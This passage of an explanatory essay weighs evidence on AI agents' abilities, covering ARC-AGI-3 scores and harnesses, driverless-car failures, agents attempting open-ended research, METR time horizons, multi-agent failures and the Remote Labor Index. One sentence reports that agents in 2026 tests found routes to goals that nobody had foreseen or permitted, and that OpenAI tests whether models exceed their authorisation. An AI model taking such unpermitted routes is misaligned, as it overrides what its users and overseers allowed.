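with a cap so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. A system that needs 100 actions where people need 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a system that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. To save money, the testers stop a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Finishing at that point would have earned it only 4% anyway.

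The foundation says people can solve all the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level. The human standard for a level is roughly the median among those who completed it, which excludes anyone who got stuck. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the game records that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for the official results. A system that scores 100% therefore does considerably better than the average person.

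When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, according to the foundation's post about it. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 62.7% may no longer be the best score in its harness, because strong new models have come out since. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that one of them, Claude Fable 5.2, has topped a general index of AI performance.

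The two harnesses differ in what the model can retain. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes the earlier part of a conversation that grows too long.

OpenAI complained about the official harness in July, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out much of the game again each turn. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

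Astra's results at different reasoning settings support this explanation. In the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with private reasoning off but only 17.5% with it set to low. A plausible reason is that a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its replies, which the harness keeps. In OpenAI's harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

Astra seems to be much better than Sol at working out rules, provided that it can still use what it has worked out. Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8% in the same standard harness, so OpenAI's context management can't explain the difference. Sol also scored only 38.3% with its reasoning preserved, on the easier public games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes the software around the model, and points out that many reports wrongly compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from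 a different harness.

OpenAI's harness also gives no hints about the games, unlike the specialized harnesses that researchers tried before the launch. One of those raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, presumably because its builders had supplied a strategy that suited only the first game.

The 99.9% is probably the fairer figure for comparison with people. The human testers could remember their reasoning from a minute earlier, and a person who forgot it after every move would do badly too. The 62.7% is a better indication of whether a model records what it will need later, which matters in jobs too long for any context window.

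In OpenAI's harness, Astra at its highest setting used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even once AI could win the games. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

In its notes, Astra recorded objects, positions and rules in its own compact, algebra-like notation, which it used to plan several moves ahead. In a third harness, where it could also run code, it wrote small programs to simulate the games. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added rules for fighting and for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

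Astra built a usable model of each game while playing it, which is some evidence against LeCun's claim that language models can't plan in unfamiliar situations because they lack an adequate world model. But the games had few, exact rules, and the same action in the same position always had the same effect. LeCun is more concerned with situations such as folding a shirt, where nobody can write down all the relevant details.

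Some of the earlier failures may have come from the way the games look. *DiG-bench* (2026), which tests discovery in text games, translated five public ARC-AGI-3 games into text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official games, needed an average of 29 steps a level in these versions, compared with 47 for people. The sample is small, and the paper calls the comparison crude because a translation into text may make a rule easier to spot. Opus 4.6's success with the specialized harness also suggests that models could read the original grids well enough when they had a strategy.

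A more serious doubt is whether the private games are still unfamiliar to the newest models. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train on them, and says this probably happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of the test. While solving a puzzle from one of those versions, Gemini 3 used the test's numbering of colours, which nobody had given it. To prevent this, the foundation made the private ARC-AGI-3 games differ from the public ones, so memorization is unlikely. But training on many other games that come without instructions could still have taught Astra useful habits for this type of game. Supporters of current methods would regard such habits as the general ability they hope for.

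ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is human-level AI. ARC Prize's games are small and closed, and each has a definite goal. An office assistant often faces unknown rules too, such as how a client's booking system works, but she can do harm there by pressing buttons to see what happens.

### When a known method breaks down

A player in an unfamiliar game at least knows that she doesn't know the rules. But when a familiar method stops working, she may keep using it, so much of the problem is noticing the change.

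In *Advancing Improvisation in Human-Robot Construction Collaboration*, Atibila, Kamat and Menassa (2026) distinguish learning, which covers variations on a known kind of task, from improvisation, which is for situations where neither demonstrations nor past experience give direct guidance. For example, a robot that has learned to fit ceiling panels might cope with a new size of panel, but it would have to improvise if a pipe blocked the ceiling. They reviewed 214 articles about construction robots and found that most of the work was at the lower levels of their scale, where robots follow people's directions, adjust their movements or imitate demonstrations. Because the review covers what researchers have worked on, it is only indirect evidence of what robots could do.

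They also note that forepersons on building sites often improvise a new plan, which the crew then carries out. One resourceful person may therefore be the wrong standard for judging a robot, because people often improvise together.

Using an object for something it wasn't made for is a simple kind of improvisation. People can be bad at this, a problem psychologists call functional fixedness. A well-known example is failing to see that a box of drawing pins could also serve as a shelf. *MacGyver: Are Large Language Models Creative Problem Solvers?*, a 2024 paper by Yufei Tian and colleagues, tested this kind of improvisation with more than 1,600 practical problems. People did well on problems in familiar settings and worse on those that needed specialist knowledge. The language models attempted a wider range of problems but often proposed physically impossible steps. They did better when the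 researchers had them check each step of a plan and revise it.

The models in that study are now old, and they only had to describe a solution. An agent that tries out its idea could quickly discover that a rope is too short, but it has to notice the failure itself, whereas the MacGyver problems state what is wrong. For this reason, Ritchie and colleagues treat changing course after a failed step, such as a search that finds nothing, as a separate ability.

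DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a programme called SAIL-ON in 2019 to study changes that come without warning. Ted Senator, who ran it, asked how a chess program would detect that the board had become larger, or that the aim was now to capture all the pawns. Researchers in the programme changed the rules or physics of games such as Monopoly and Minecraft without revealing when, then measured whether a system detected the change and how well it played afterwards.

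HYDRA, a system developed for this kind of test, has an explicit model of its game and compares the model's predictions with what happens. If a pole it is balancing on a moving cart keeps falling faster than predicted, HYDRA searches for a small change to the model, such as stronger gravity, that would explain the difference. It then plans with the corrected model.

HYDRA detects a problem and repairs its method in separate steps, and a person can inspect both. But people had to write the original model, and HYDRA's repairs are limited to changes that its designers gave it a way to represent. McCarthy would have called this a bounded situation. A language model isn't limited to a fixed list of changes, but it has no built-in mechanism for detecting when its expectations fail.

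Driverless cars provide evidence from outside the laboratory. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise, which struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and followed the usual procedure of pulling over, which dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but a human driver who knew there was somebody under the car wouldn't have done it.

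Waymo's driverless cars failed in a different way during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A fire at a substation left about 130,000 customers without electricity and put out traffic lights across much of the city. The cars had a method for this, which was to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo said a few days later that they had got past more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many asked at once that the answers came late. Cars stood still in the road, traffic built up behind them, and Waymo suspended its service.

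This can happen suddenly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company has 800 cars, each asks for help once every four hours, and each answer takes a minute. On average, about three cars need help at any time. If a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes, the company needs about 160 people answering without a break. Asking a person is a good fallback when cars get into trouble at different times, but not when a power cut affects them all at once.

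Waymo's cars had a method for dark traffic lights and applied it most of the time, but they had no way to use the fact that the whole city had lost power. That fact would have made the twentieth dark light much easier to interpret than the first. Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This should help in the next power cut, but people changed the method after the event.

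Neither company's cars were running the kind of agent that does office work, so these cases are weak evidence of how Astra would handle a closed restaurant. Agents in 2026 tests also found routes to a goal that nobody had foreseen or permitted, and OpenAI has built a test of whether its models go beyond what they are authorised to do when a task is difficult or impossible. An agent therefore has to find alternatives and also judge which ones its user would accept.

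### When the goal is vague

It is fairly clear what counts as success when a car reaches a dark traffic light or a player starts an unfamiliar game. The car has to cross the junction safely. The game's goal is hidden, but the game moves to the next level when the player reaches it. Research often has no such signal, so somebody has to decide what evidence would answer the question and whether the answer is any good.

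In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data in a table have changed so much that a model may no longer handle them well. An agent received each paper's central question, but not the paper itself, and had to write its own paper. The original researchers then marked the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

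The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the web. They read the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People stepped in only for practical matters, such as a bug in the harness, a deadline extension and a request to make the writing clearer. Nearly all the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

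The two papers scored two and one on a scale of one to six, both clear rejections. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches. The agents mostly went wrong afterwards, when they tested good ideas on small or artificial datasets, got weak results and dropped the ideas. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and then argued that no approach would work, which the reviewer called a huge leap from a few failed attempts.

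The agents also received good criticism but made little use of it. They had to submit drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the points that the human experts later made, including that some examples looked hand-picked. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although both had time left and had spent less than half of their model budget.

This resembles the common-sense failures in which a model had a relevant fact but didn't use it. The agents' own review process never accepted a draft, so they had the information that their papers weren't good enough, but they didn't respond by trying something else. Kirgis and colleagues call this a lack of creative problem solving, but some of them attribute it to poor reasoning or to sticking to an early belief.

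To check whether the harness was to blame, they repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. Sol did find a realistic set of data, an improvement, but otherwise made much the same mistakes. It also spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for developing its best idea. A harness that preserves a model's reasoning evidently doesn't help as much here as it did in the games.

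Two questions are too few to support a general claim about research. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach because they had spent months on the same questions. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team also couldn't test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do AI research.

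The study also didn't give any person six days and the same instructions, and a competent doctoral student might not have produced an acceptable paper either. But the harshest criticisms were about poorly chosen data and conclusions that didn't follow, which a student with half her budget unspent would probably have tried to fix. The agents also had to submit a paper whatever they found, while a student who had found nothing could have told her supervisor so.

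OpenAI's own figures cover far more tasks but in less detail. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Because this counts only successes, the system must have completed less than half of all such tasks alone.

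A person might intervene to correct a serious mistake or just to answer a question that any new colleague would ask, so the figure doesn't measure poor judgement directly. The definition is more informative, because in an intern's tasks a person has already made the goal precise. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI hopes to have, by March 2028, a system that can set its own research questions.

### Which case is hardest

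Vague goals look hardest for now. Two strong models from mid-2026 failed at them in similar ways, despite generous resources. Unknown rules were a severe obstacle in March, but by September Astra scored nearly full marks on games built to test them. The difficulty of broken methods is harder to judge, because the best evidence comes from cars, specialized game players and old language models.

The difference may depend more on how easy it is to tell that an attempt has failed than on how unfamiliar the situation is. A player who misunderstands a game doesn't reach the next level. In research, a weak result could mean that the idea was wrong or that the experiment was too small to show anything, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study tended to assume the idea was wrong. Reinforcement learning also works best where success is easy to check, so models have probably had the least useful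 practice on vague goals.

If this is right, an agent should soon be able to handle the closed restaurant, because it can check whether another has a table. It will have more trouble if the manager asks it to arrange something that will win the client back. It could book a table and receive a confirmation, but the confirmation wouldn't show whether dinner was a good choice.

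## Do small errors add up over long tasks?

Arranging a client dinner might take an agent a hundred steps, counting every search, email and form. Suppose it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake. It then gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that is right 99% of the time would finish a hundred steps without an error only 37% of the time. In 2023 LeCun used an argument of this kind in a talk, with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (Language models are autoregressive because they produce one token at a time.)

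Small gains in accuracy also compound over long tasks. If the agent got each step right 99.9% of the time, it would finish a hundred steps 90% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of steps a system completes half the time as ln 0.5/ln *p*, where *p* is its accuracy per step. That is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show up in a test of single steps, therefore lets the system complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

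Repairing mistakes helps in the same way. If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but catches and fixes nine in ten of those errors before they do harm, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it too can complete 693 steps half the time. So the argument that long tasks must fail depends on the error rate staying the same throughout and the agent repairing nothing.

### How METR measures long tasks

Most of the evidence comes from METR's time horizons. METR pays skilled programmers and security specialists to do self-contained tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful people's times as the length of the task. An agent then attempts each task about six times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

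1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems wouldn't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each fix exposes another problem.

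Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's 2026 update, estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of computing spending. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

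METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To locate a horizon, it needs many tasks of about that length, and the model has to fail roughly half of them. Such tasks are expensive because each one takes days of skilled people's time, and people often have to mark the results by hand. The human testers also failed the longest tasks more than half the time, which leaves fewer completion times to average. Once a model solves nearly all the tasks, a handful of them or the choice of curve fitted to the results can determine whether its estimated horizon is 20 hours or 60.

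Very high reliability is hard to measure for a similar reason. If one task in a hundred is broken, even a perfect model scores 99%.

### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple explanation for METR's results: a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of a task, given that it hasn't failed yet, where task length is measured by how long a person would take. If this rate is constant, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This is the *p*ⁿ argument again, with minutes in place of steps.

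If the hazard rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. METR measured these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord thought was close enough given the noise. On the same assumption, the 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes.

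Mineault and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with newer models. The ratio was about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, as expected if the hazard rate were constant. For the leading models from GPT-4 to Mythos it was about 0.2, and barely changed while the 50% horizon grew 240-fold. Mineault and colleagues put the ratio for people at 0.04. They conclude that models' hazard rate now falls as a task goes on, though less than it does for people. Ord also changed his mind in February 2026, and now thinks agents' hazard rates probably decline during a task.

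The ratios are easier to interpret as success rates. A common formula for curves of this kind is

*S*(*t*) = 0.5ˣ, where *x* = (*t*/*t*₅₀)ᵏ.

*S*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *t*₅₀ is the 50% horizon. When *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant, and when *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Ratios of 0.32, 0.2 and 0.04 correspond to a *k* of 1, about 0.70 and about 0.35. If all three curves had a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the success rates would be:

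| Length of task | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Models since GPT-4 (*k* ≈ 0.70) | People (*k* ≈ 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 91% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 77% | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 16% | 32% |

With the same 50% horizon, a lower ratio means more success on tasks longer than the horizon but less on shorter ones, so it isn't always better. A manager who gives her assistant one-hour jobs, for example, would be better off with the constant hazard rate. The figures for very long tasks also depend on the formula. METR's type of curve, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and the same ratio of 0.2, would give 23% for the 64-hour task instead of 16%.

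The human ratio is much less certain than the others. Mineault and colleagues estimated, rather than measured, the length of task that people complete 80% of the time. They fitted a curve through two values from METR's first paper, a success rate of 50% at about 90 minutes and 20% at 16 hours. The curve implies that skilled professionals fail a fifth of the time on tasks that take less than four minutes.

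METR doesn't trust the 90-minute figure either. It had paid people for up to eight hours a task, so it expected their horizon to be about eight hours. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that the payment scheme made the horizon artificially low by encouraging people to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they could expect to earn more. If the true horizon were eight hours and the 20% at 16 hours were correct, *k* would be about 1.2 and the ratio 0.39, higher than the models' ratio. That isn't a better estimate, because a different payment scheme would probably have raised the 20% as well. But correcting one number changes the ratio tenfold, so the 0.04 is unreliable.

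Ord had already pointed out in 2025 another problem, which is that METR fits a separate curve for each model but combines people of different ability in its human curve. Even if every person had a constant hazard rate, the combined curve would fall more slowly than a curve with a single half-life, because the strongest people would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

### Easy tasks and hard ones

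Combining tasks of different difficulty has the same effect, which casts doubt on the models' ratio too. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent's hazard rate stays constant during each task. It would succeed on about 73% of one-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. A single half-life that gave 45% at four hours would give only 4% at 16 hours. Nearly all of the agent's successes on long tasks are on the easy ones, so anyone who assumed that the tasks were equally hard would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes steadier as it works.

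METR's tasks do differ in this way. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the remaining third. So a 50% success rate doesn't mean that GPT-5 has an even chance on each task, as the *p*ⁿ argument might suggest.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve with *k* below 1 can always come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant or rising hazard rate. More data of the same kind wouldn't rule this out. The fall in the ratio from 0.3 to 0.2 therefore doesn't show that models have become better at recovering from mistakes during a task.

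Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the hazard rate is constant. If it is, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and so does requiring two separate attempts to succeed. The chance of succeeding twice in two attempts at a four-hour task should therefore equal the chance of succeeding once at an eight-hour task. This holds for both easy and hard tasks, so it also holds for a mixture of them if the mixture is the same at every length. If the hazard rate falls during a task, the two chances should be equal when the longer task is more than twice the length of the shorter one, and if it rises, when the longer task is less than twice the length.

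Zhao applied this test to METR's public records. For the strongest models, the match typically came at only about 1.3 to 1.4 times the length, which suggests a rising hazard rate. No model clearly showed a falling one in the main analyses. But the result isn't robust. When Zhao used only the tasks in METR's newer data that METR had timed with people, none of the ten strongest models clearly differed from a constant rate. The calculation also assumes that an agent's attempts at a task are independent, and that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, though the basic comparison is simple enough to check by hand.

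A rising rate could mean that early mistakes cause later ones. It could also mean that tasks which take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for AI. Researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart.

### Making one task longer

Sinha and colleagues did this with a very simple task. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, they gave the model one word, and it had to look up the word's number and add that number to a running total. The model didn't need outside knowledge or have to make its own plan.

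In the first experiment, the models had to answer immediately. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% a turn, it would have had about a 50% chance of getting through 69. The models became less accurate as the task went on, so assuming a constant error rate overestimated how many turns they would complete without a mistake.

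The longer context was part of the reason, but the models' own mistakes also mattered. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers was wrong. When every earlier answer was correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more mistakes they made. A plausible explanation is that training on text teaches a model to continue in the same manner, so a series of wrong answers makes another more likely. In that case errors aren't independent, and a model does worse on a long task than *p*ⁿ predicts.

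This effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when all the earlier answers were wrong. In a harder test that required all the additions in a single turn, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If GPT-5's error rate was steady, it made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. By 2025, the best reasoning models could carry out a long mechanical procedure very reliably. This refutes the simplest version of the argument that models must fail at long tasks, though ordinary work requires many decisions that addition doesn't.

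The experiment with edited records also gives little evidence about whether models can fix their mistakes. It counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even if the running total was already wrong. The reasoning models had stopped making extra mistakes in response to old ones, but they wouldn't necessarily have found and fixed the old ones. Telling models that answer immediately to check their answers only partly solved the problem.

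### Noticing and repairing mistakes

METR has looked at whether agents repair their mistakes when working on its tasks. Its researchers read a sample of failed attempts by GPT-4 and by o1, which OpenAI released about a year after that version of GPT-4. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, once put some code in the wrong place, failed several times to move it, and then solved the problem by rewriting the whole file.

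Giving up too early accounted for about a quarter of GPT-4's failures and half of o1's, though the increase may partly be because o1 failed on harder tasks. The agent often submitted an answer without looking at all the information it needed. Without checking its work, it couldn't repair mistakes it hadn't noticed.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least got error messages when something was wrong. Agents did much worse on tasks without clear feedback, such as working out a hidden mathematical function when every query carried a penalty. A wrong address on an invitation wouldn't produce an error message either.

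METR also scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, including whether a mistake was irreversible and whether the environment changed while the agent worked. Each kind lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, after accounting for task length. The average task had only about three of them, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Success rates rose about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, so messiness seems to delay progress more than stop it. But few of METR's tasks carry serious consequences for a single mistake, so its horizons mostly describe work in which an agent can try again, and may be too long for jobs where it has only one chance.

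The benefit of a second attempt or a second opinion depends on why the agent failed. If it slipped by chance, another copy of the same model may well spot the error. But GPT-5 failed some tasks near its horizon every time, and running it again on those would probably have wasted money.

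## Can separate abilities be joined into one dependable system?

The assistant in the client dinner example sent the client to the old address even though it had booked the new restaurant. Developers can join abilities in three main ways: train one network to do everything, connect a model to tools through a harness, or design separate parts for memory, perception and planning and decide how they communicate. Most agents in use today combine the first two. Any of these designs can lose the new address, though at different points.

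### One model trained on everything

Inside a single network, abilities share information as lists of numbers. The network cuts a photograph into small squares and converts each square into the same kind of list it uses for a word. It then processes the squares and words together, so a notice in a photograph of the restaurant's door can affect the next word of an email, even though no programmer connected sight to writing. The same method can also handle movement. For RT-2, a robot model from 2023, Google DeepMind divided the range of each arm movement into 256 steps and trained the network to output a step's number as if it were a word.

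Such a system can lose some information at its inputs and outputs. The squares may be too coarse to preserve small print, and 256 steps spread over half a metre are about 2 millimetres apart, which is too far for threading a needle. Whatever reaches the context window stays there, but the model can still use the wrong part of it. For example, the old and new addresses are both in the window, and the model may copy the old one because last year's invitation is the obvious text to reuse. Developers can train the model on more whole jobs, but they can't easily find and fix a faulty link between booking and inviting, because nobody built that link as a separate part.

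Robot tests provide some evidence that abilities do combine within one network. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says that the model works from camera images, beat most systems built specifically to control robots, and improved even on robot tasks for which it had no explicit training. That last claim suggests that progress elsewhere carried over to movement, but it comes from the company selling the model, which may still have had a good deal of related training.

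### A model with tools and a harness

An agent's tools and its model communicate mostly in text, and information can be lost in each exchange. The model's request to a booking site may leave out the private room. If the harness converts the restaurant's web page to plain text, a closure notice in an image disappears. When the context window fills up, the summary may keep "restaurant booked" but drop the address. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from harnesses that preserved different amounts of information.

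Splitting a job among several agents adds exchanges. Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than 1,000 agents at once, according to Hindustan Times. Typically a coordinating agent writes a brief for each of the others, which start with little else in their context windows. An agent told to "send the usual invitation for Thursday's dinner" will follow its instructions correctly and still invite the client to the closed restaurant. Letting all the agents talk to each other isn't practical, because 1,000 agents make 499,500 pairs.

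*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri and colleagues, identifies fourteen kinds of failure in records of systems such as ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a small software company. A little over two-fifths of the failures came from flaws in the system's design, such as vague roles or no clear rule for when to stop. About a third arose between agents, which ignored each other, strayed from the task or withheld useful information. The rest were failures to check the work properly.

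In one case, an agent had to log in to an app for its user. A second agent had access to the app's instructions, which said that the username was a phone number, but it didn't pass this on. The first agent kept trying other usernames, and the task failed even though the two agents together had the information they needed. In another case, an agent checking a chess program confirmed that the code ran but not that it obeyed the rules of chess.

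Cemri and colleagues tried to repair some of the systems by rewriting the roles and changing how the agents passed work along. The best change raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points, but many failures remained. The agents ran on models that developers have long since replaced, so the proportions may be different now. Several of the fourteen kinds of failure, such as repeating a step or stopping too early, also affect agents that work alone, so dividing up the work doesn't explain them all.

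### Separate parts with fixed connections

Soar is the best-known attempt to design the connections in advance. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began it in the early 1980s, and it has a working memory that holds the current situation as symbols, for example *dinner – venue – Bistro*. Separate long-term memories store rules, facts and past episodes. Soar works in short cycles:

1. Perception adds symbols to working memory.
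2. Every rule whose conditions match the contents of working memory applies, and some of the rules propose actions.
3. Other rules compare the proposals, and Soar selects one.
4. Soar carries out the action, which changes working memory or moves something in the world.

If no rule proposes an action, or the proposals tie, Soar creates a subgoal to work out what to do. It can simulate each action, or put a cue into working memory and retrieve a matching fact or episode. When it finds an answer, it saves the result as a new rule, so it won't get stuck in the same way again. This is a simple form of learning during use, which language models with fixed weights lack.

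The client's invitation would probably go to the right place, because once the assistant has booked the substitute, the new restaurant replaces the old one in the venue entry, which every later step reads. If something goes wrong, a programmer can look up which rule applied and what working memory contained. But perception has to turn everything into symbols first. If the client is hard of hearing and needs a quiet room, Soar can take this into account only if it can represent noise and has a rule connecting noise to restaurants. A language model that reads "he struggles to hear in crowds" has a good chance of making the connection even if nobody prepared for it.

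In *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, a 2021 OECD chapter, the computer scientist Kenneth Forbus argues that the AI products of the time were pipelines. People chose the parts, connected them for a particular range of tasks, and had to rebuild the pipelines when the tasks changed. He estimates that each of the big voice assistants, such as Alexa, needed hundreds or thousands of engineers to do this work. His goal is integrated intelligence, his term for systems that have agency and maintain and adapt themselves as organisms do.

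Forbus also identifies a step that such designs tend to leave to people. Amazon's engineers decided which features of a new computing system mattered and described them in formal logic. A reasoning program then searched for bugs more thoroughly than any person could have, and some of the bugs appeared only after a sequence of more than 30 events. Forbus calls the engineers' step model formulation, and notes that the most spectacular reasoning systems start work only after it is finished. The program could not take account of any fact that the engineers had left out.

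He acknowledged that Soar and two similar architectures, ACT-R and his own group's Companions, had not come into wide daily use. Language models have since become fairly good at turning ordinary descriptions into formal ones, so a designed architecture might now work better with a language model inside it. Agents have also become more like Soar. A harness with a notes file, a search index and a second agent to check the work is also a designed architecture, even if its parts communicate in English. Nearly all tests of whole projects use a model in a harness, so they can't show which of the three approaches is best.

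### Freelance projects from start to finish

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can finish paid work. It consists of 240 projects that 358 freelancers supplied from their past jobs, including architectural plans, animations, jewellery designs and web apps. Each has the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The index excludes work that involves dealing directly with clients, so it tests an agent's ability to combine its skills more than its ability to find out what a client wants.

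Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when nearly every project fails. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate will be more informative as agents pass more projects.

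When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. The best result published since then is Claude Fable 5's, reported as both 16.1% and 15.8%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the first figure covers only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to Fable 5 before the evaluators had scored the rest. That rate corresponds to 35 projects. The 15.8% that the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs later listed corresponds to 38 of 240, so it is very probably the result for the full set, and the one to use.

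Both the models and the test setup changed during the sixfold rise, which took under eight months. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a better harness for the newer models, with more than thirty professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project, and a critic agent that reviews the work and sends it back for revision. The spending limit rose from $30 a project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3% with the same kind of harness, so Fable 5's lead over them probably comes mostly from the model. How much of the earlier improvement came from the harness is unclear.

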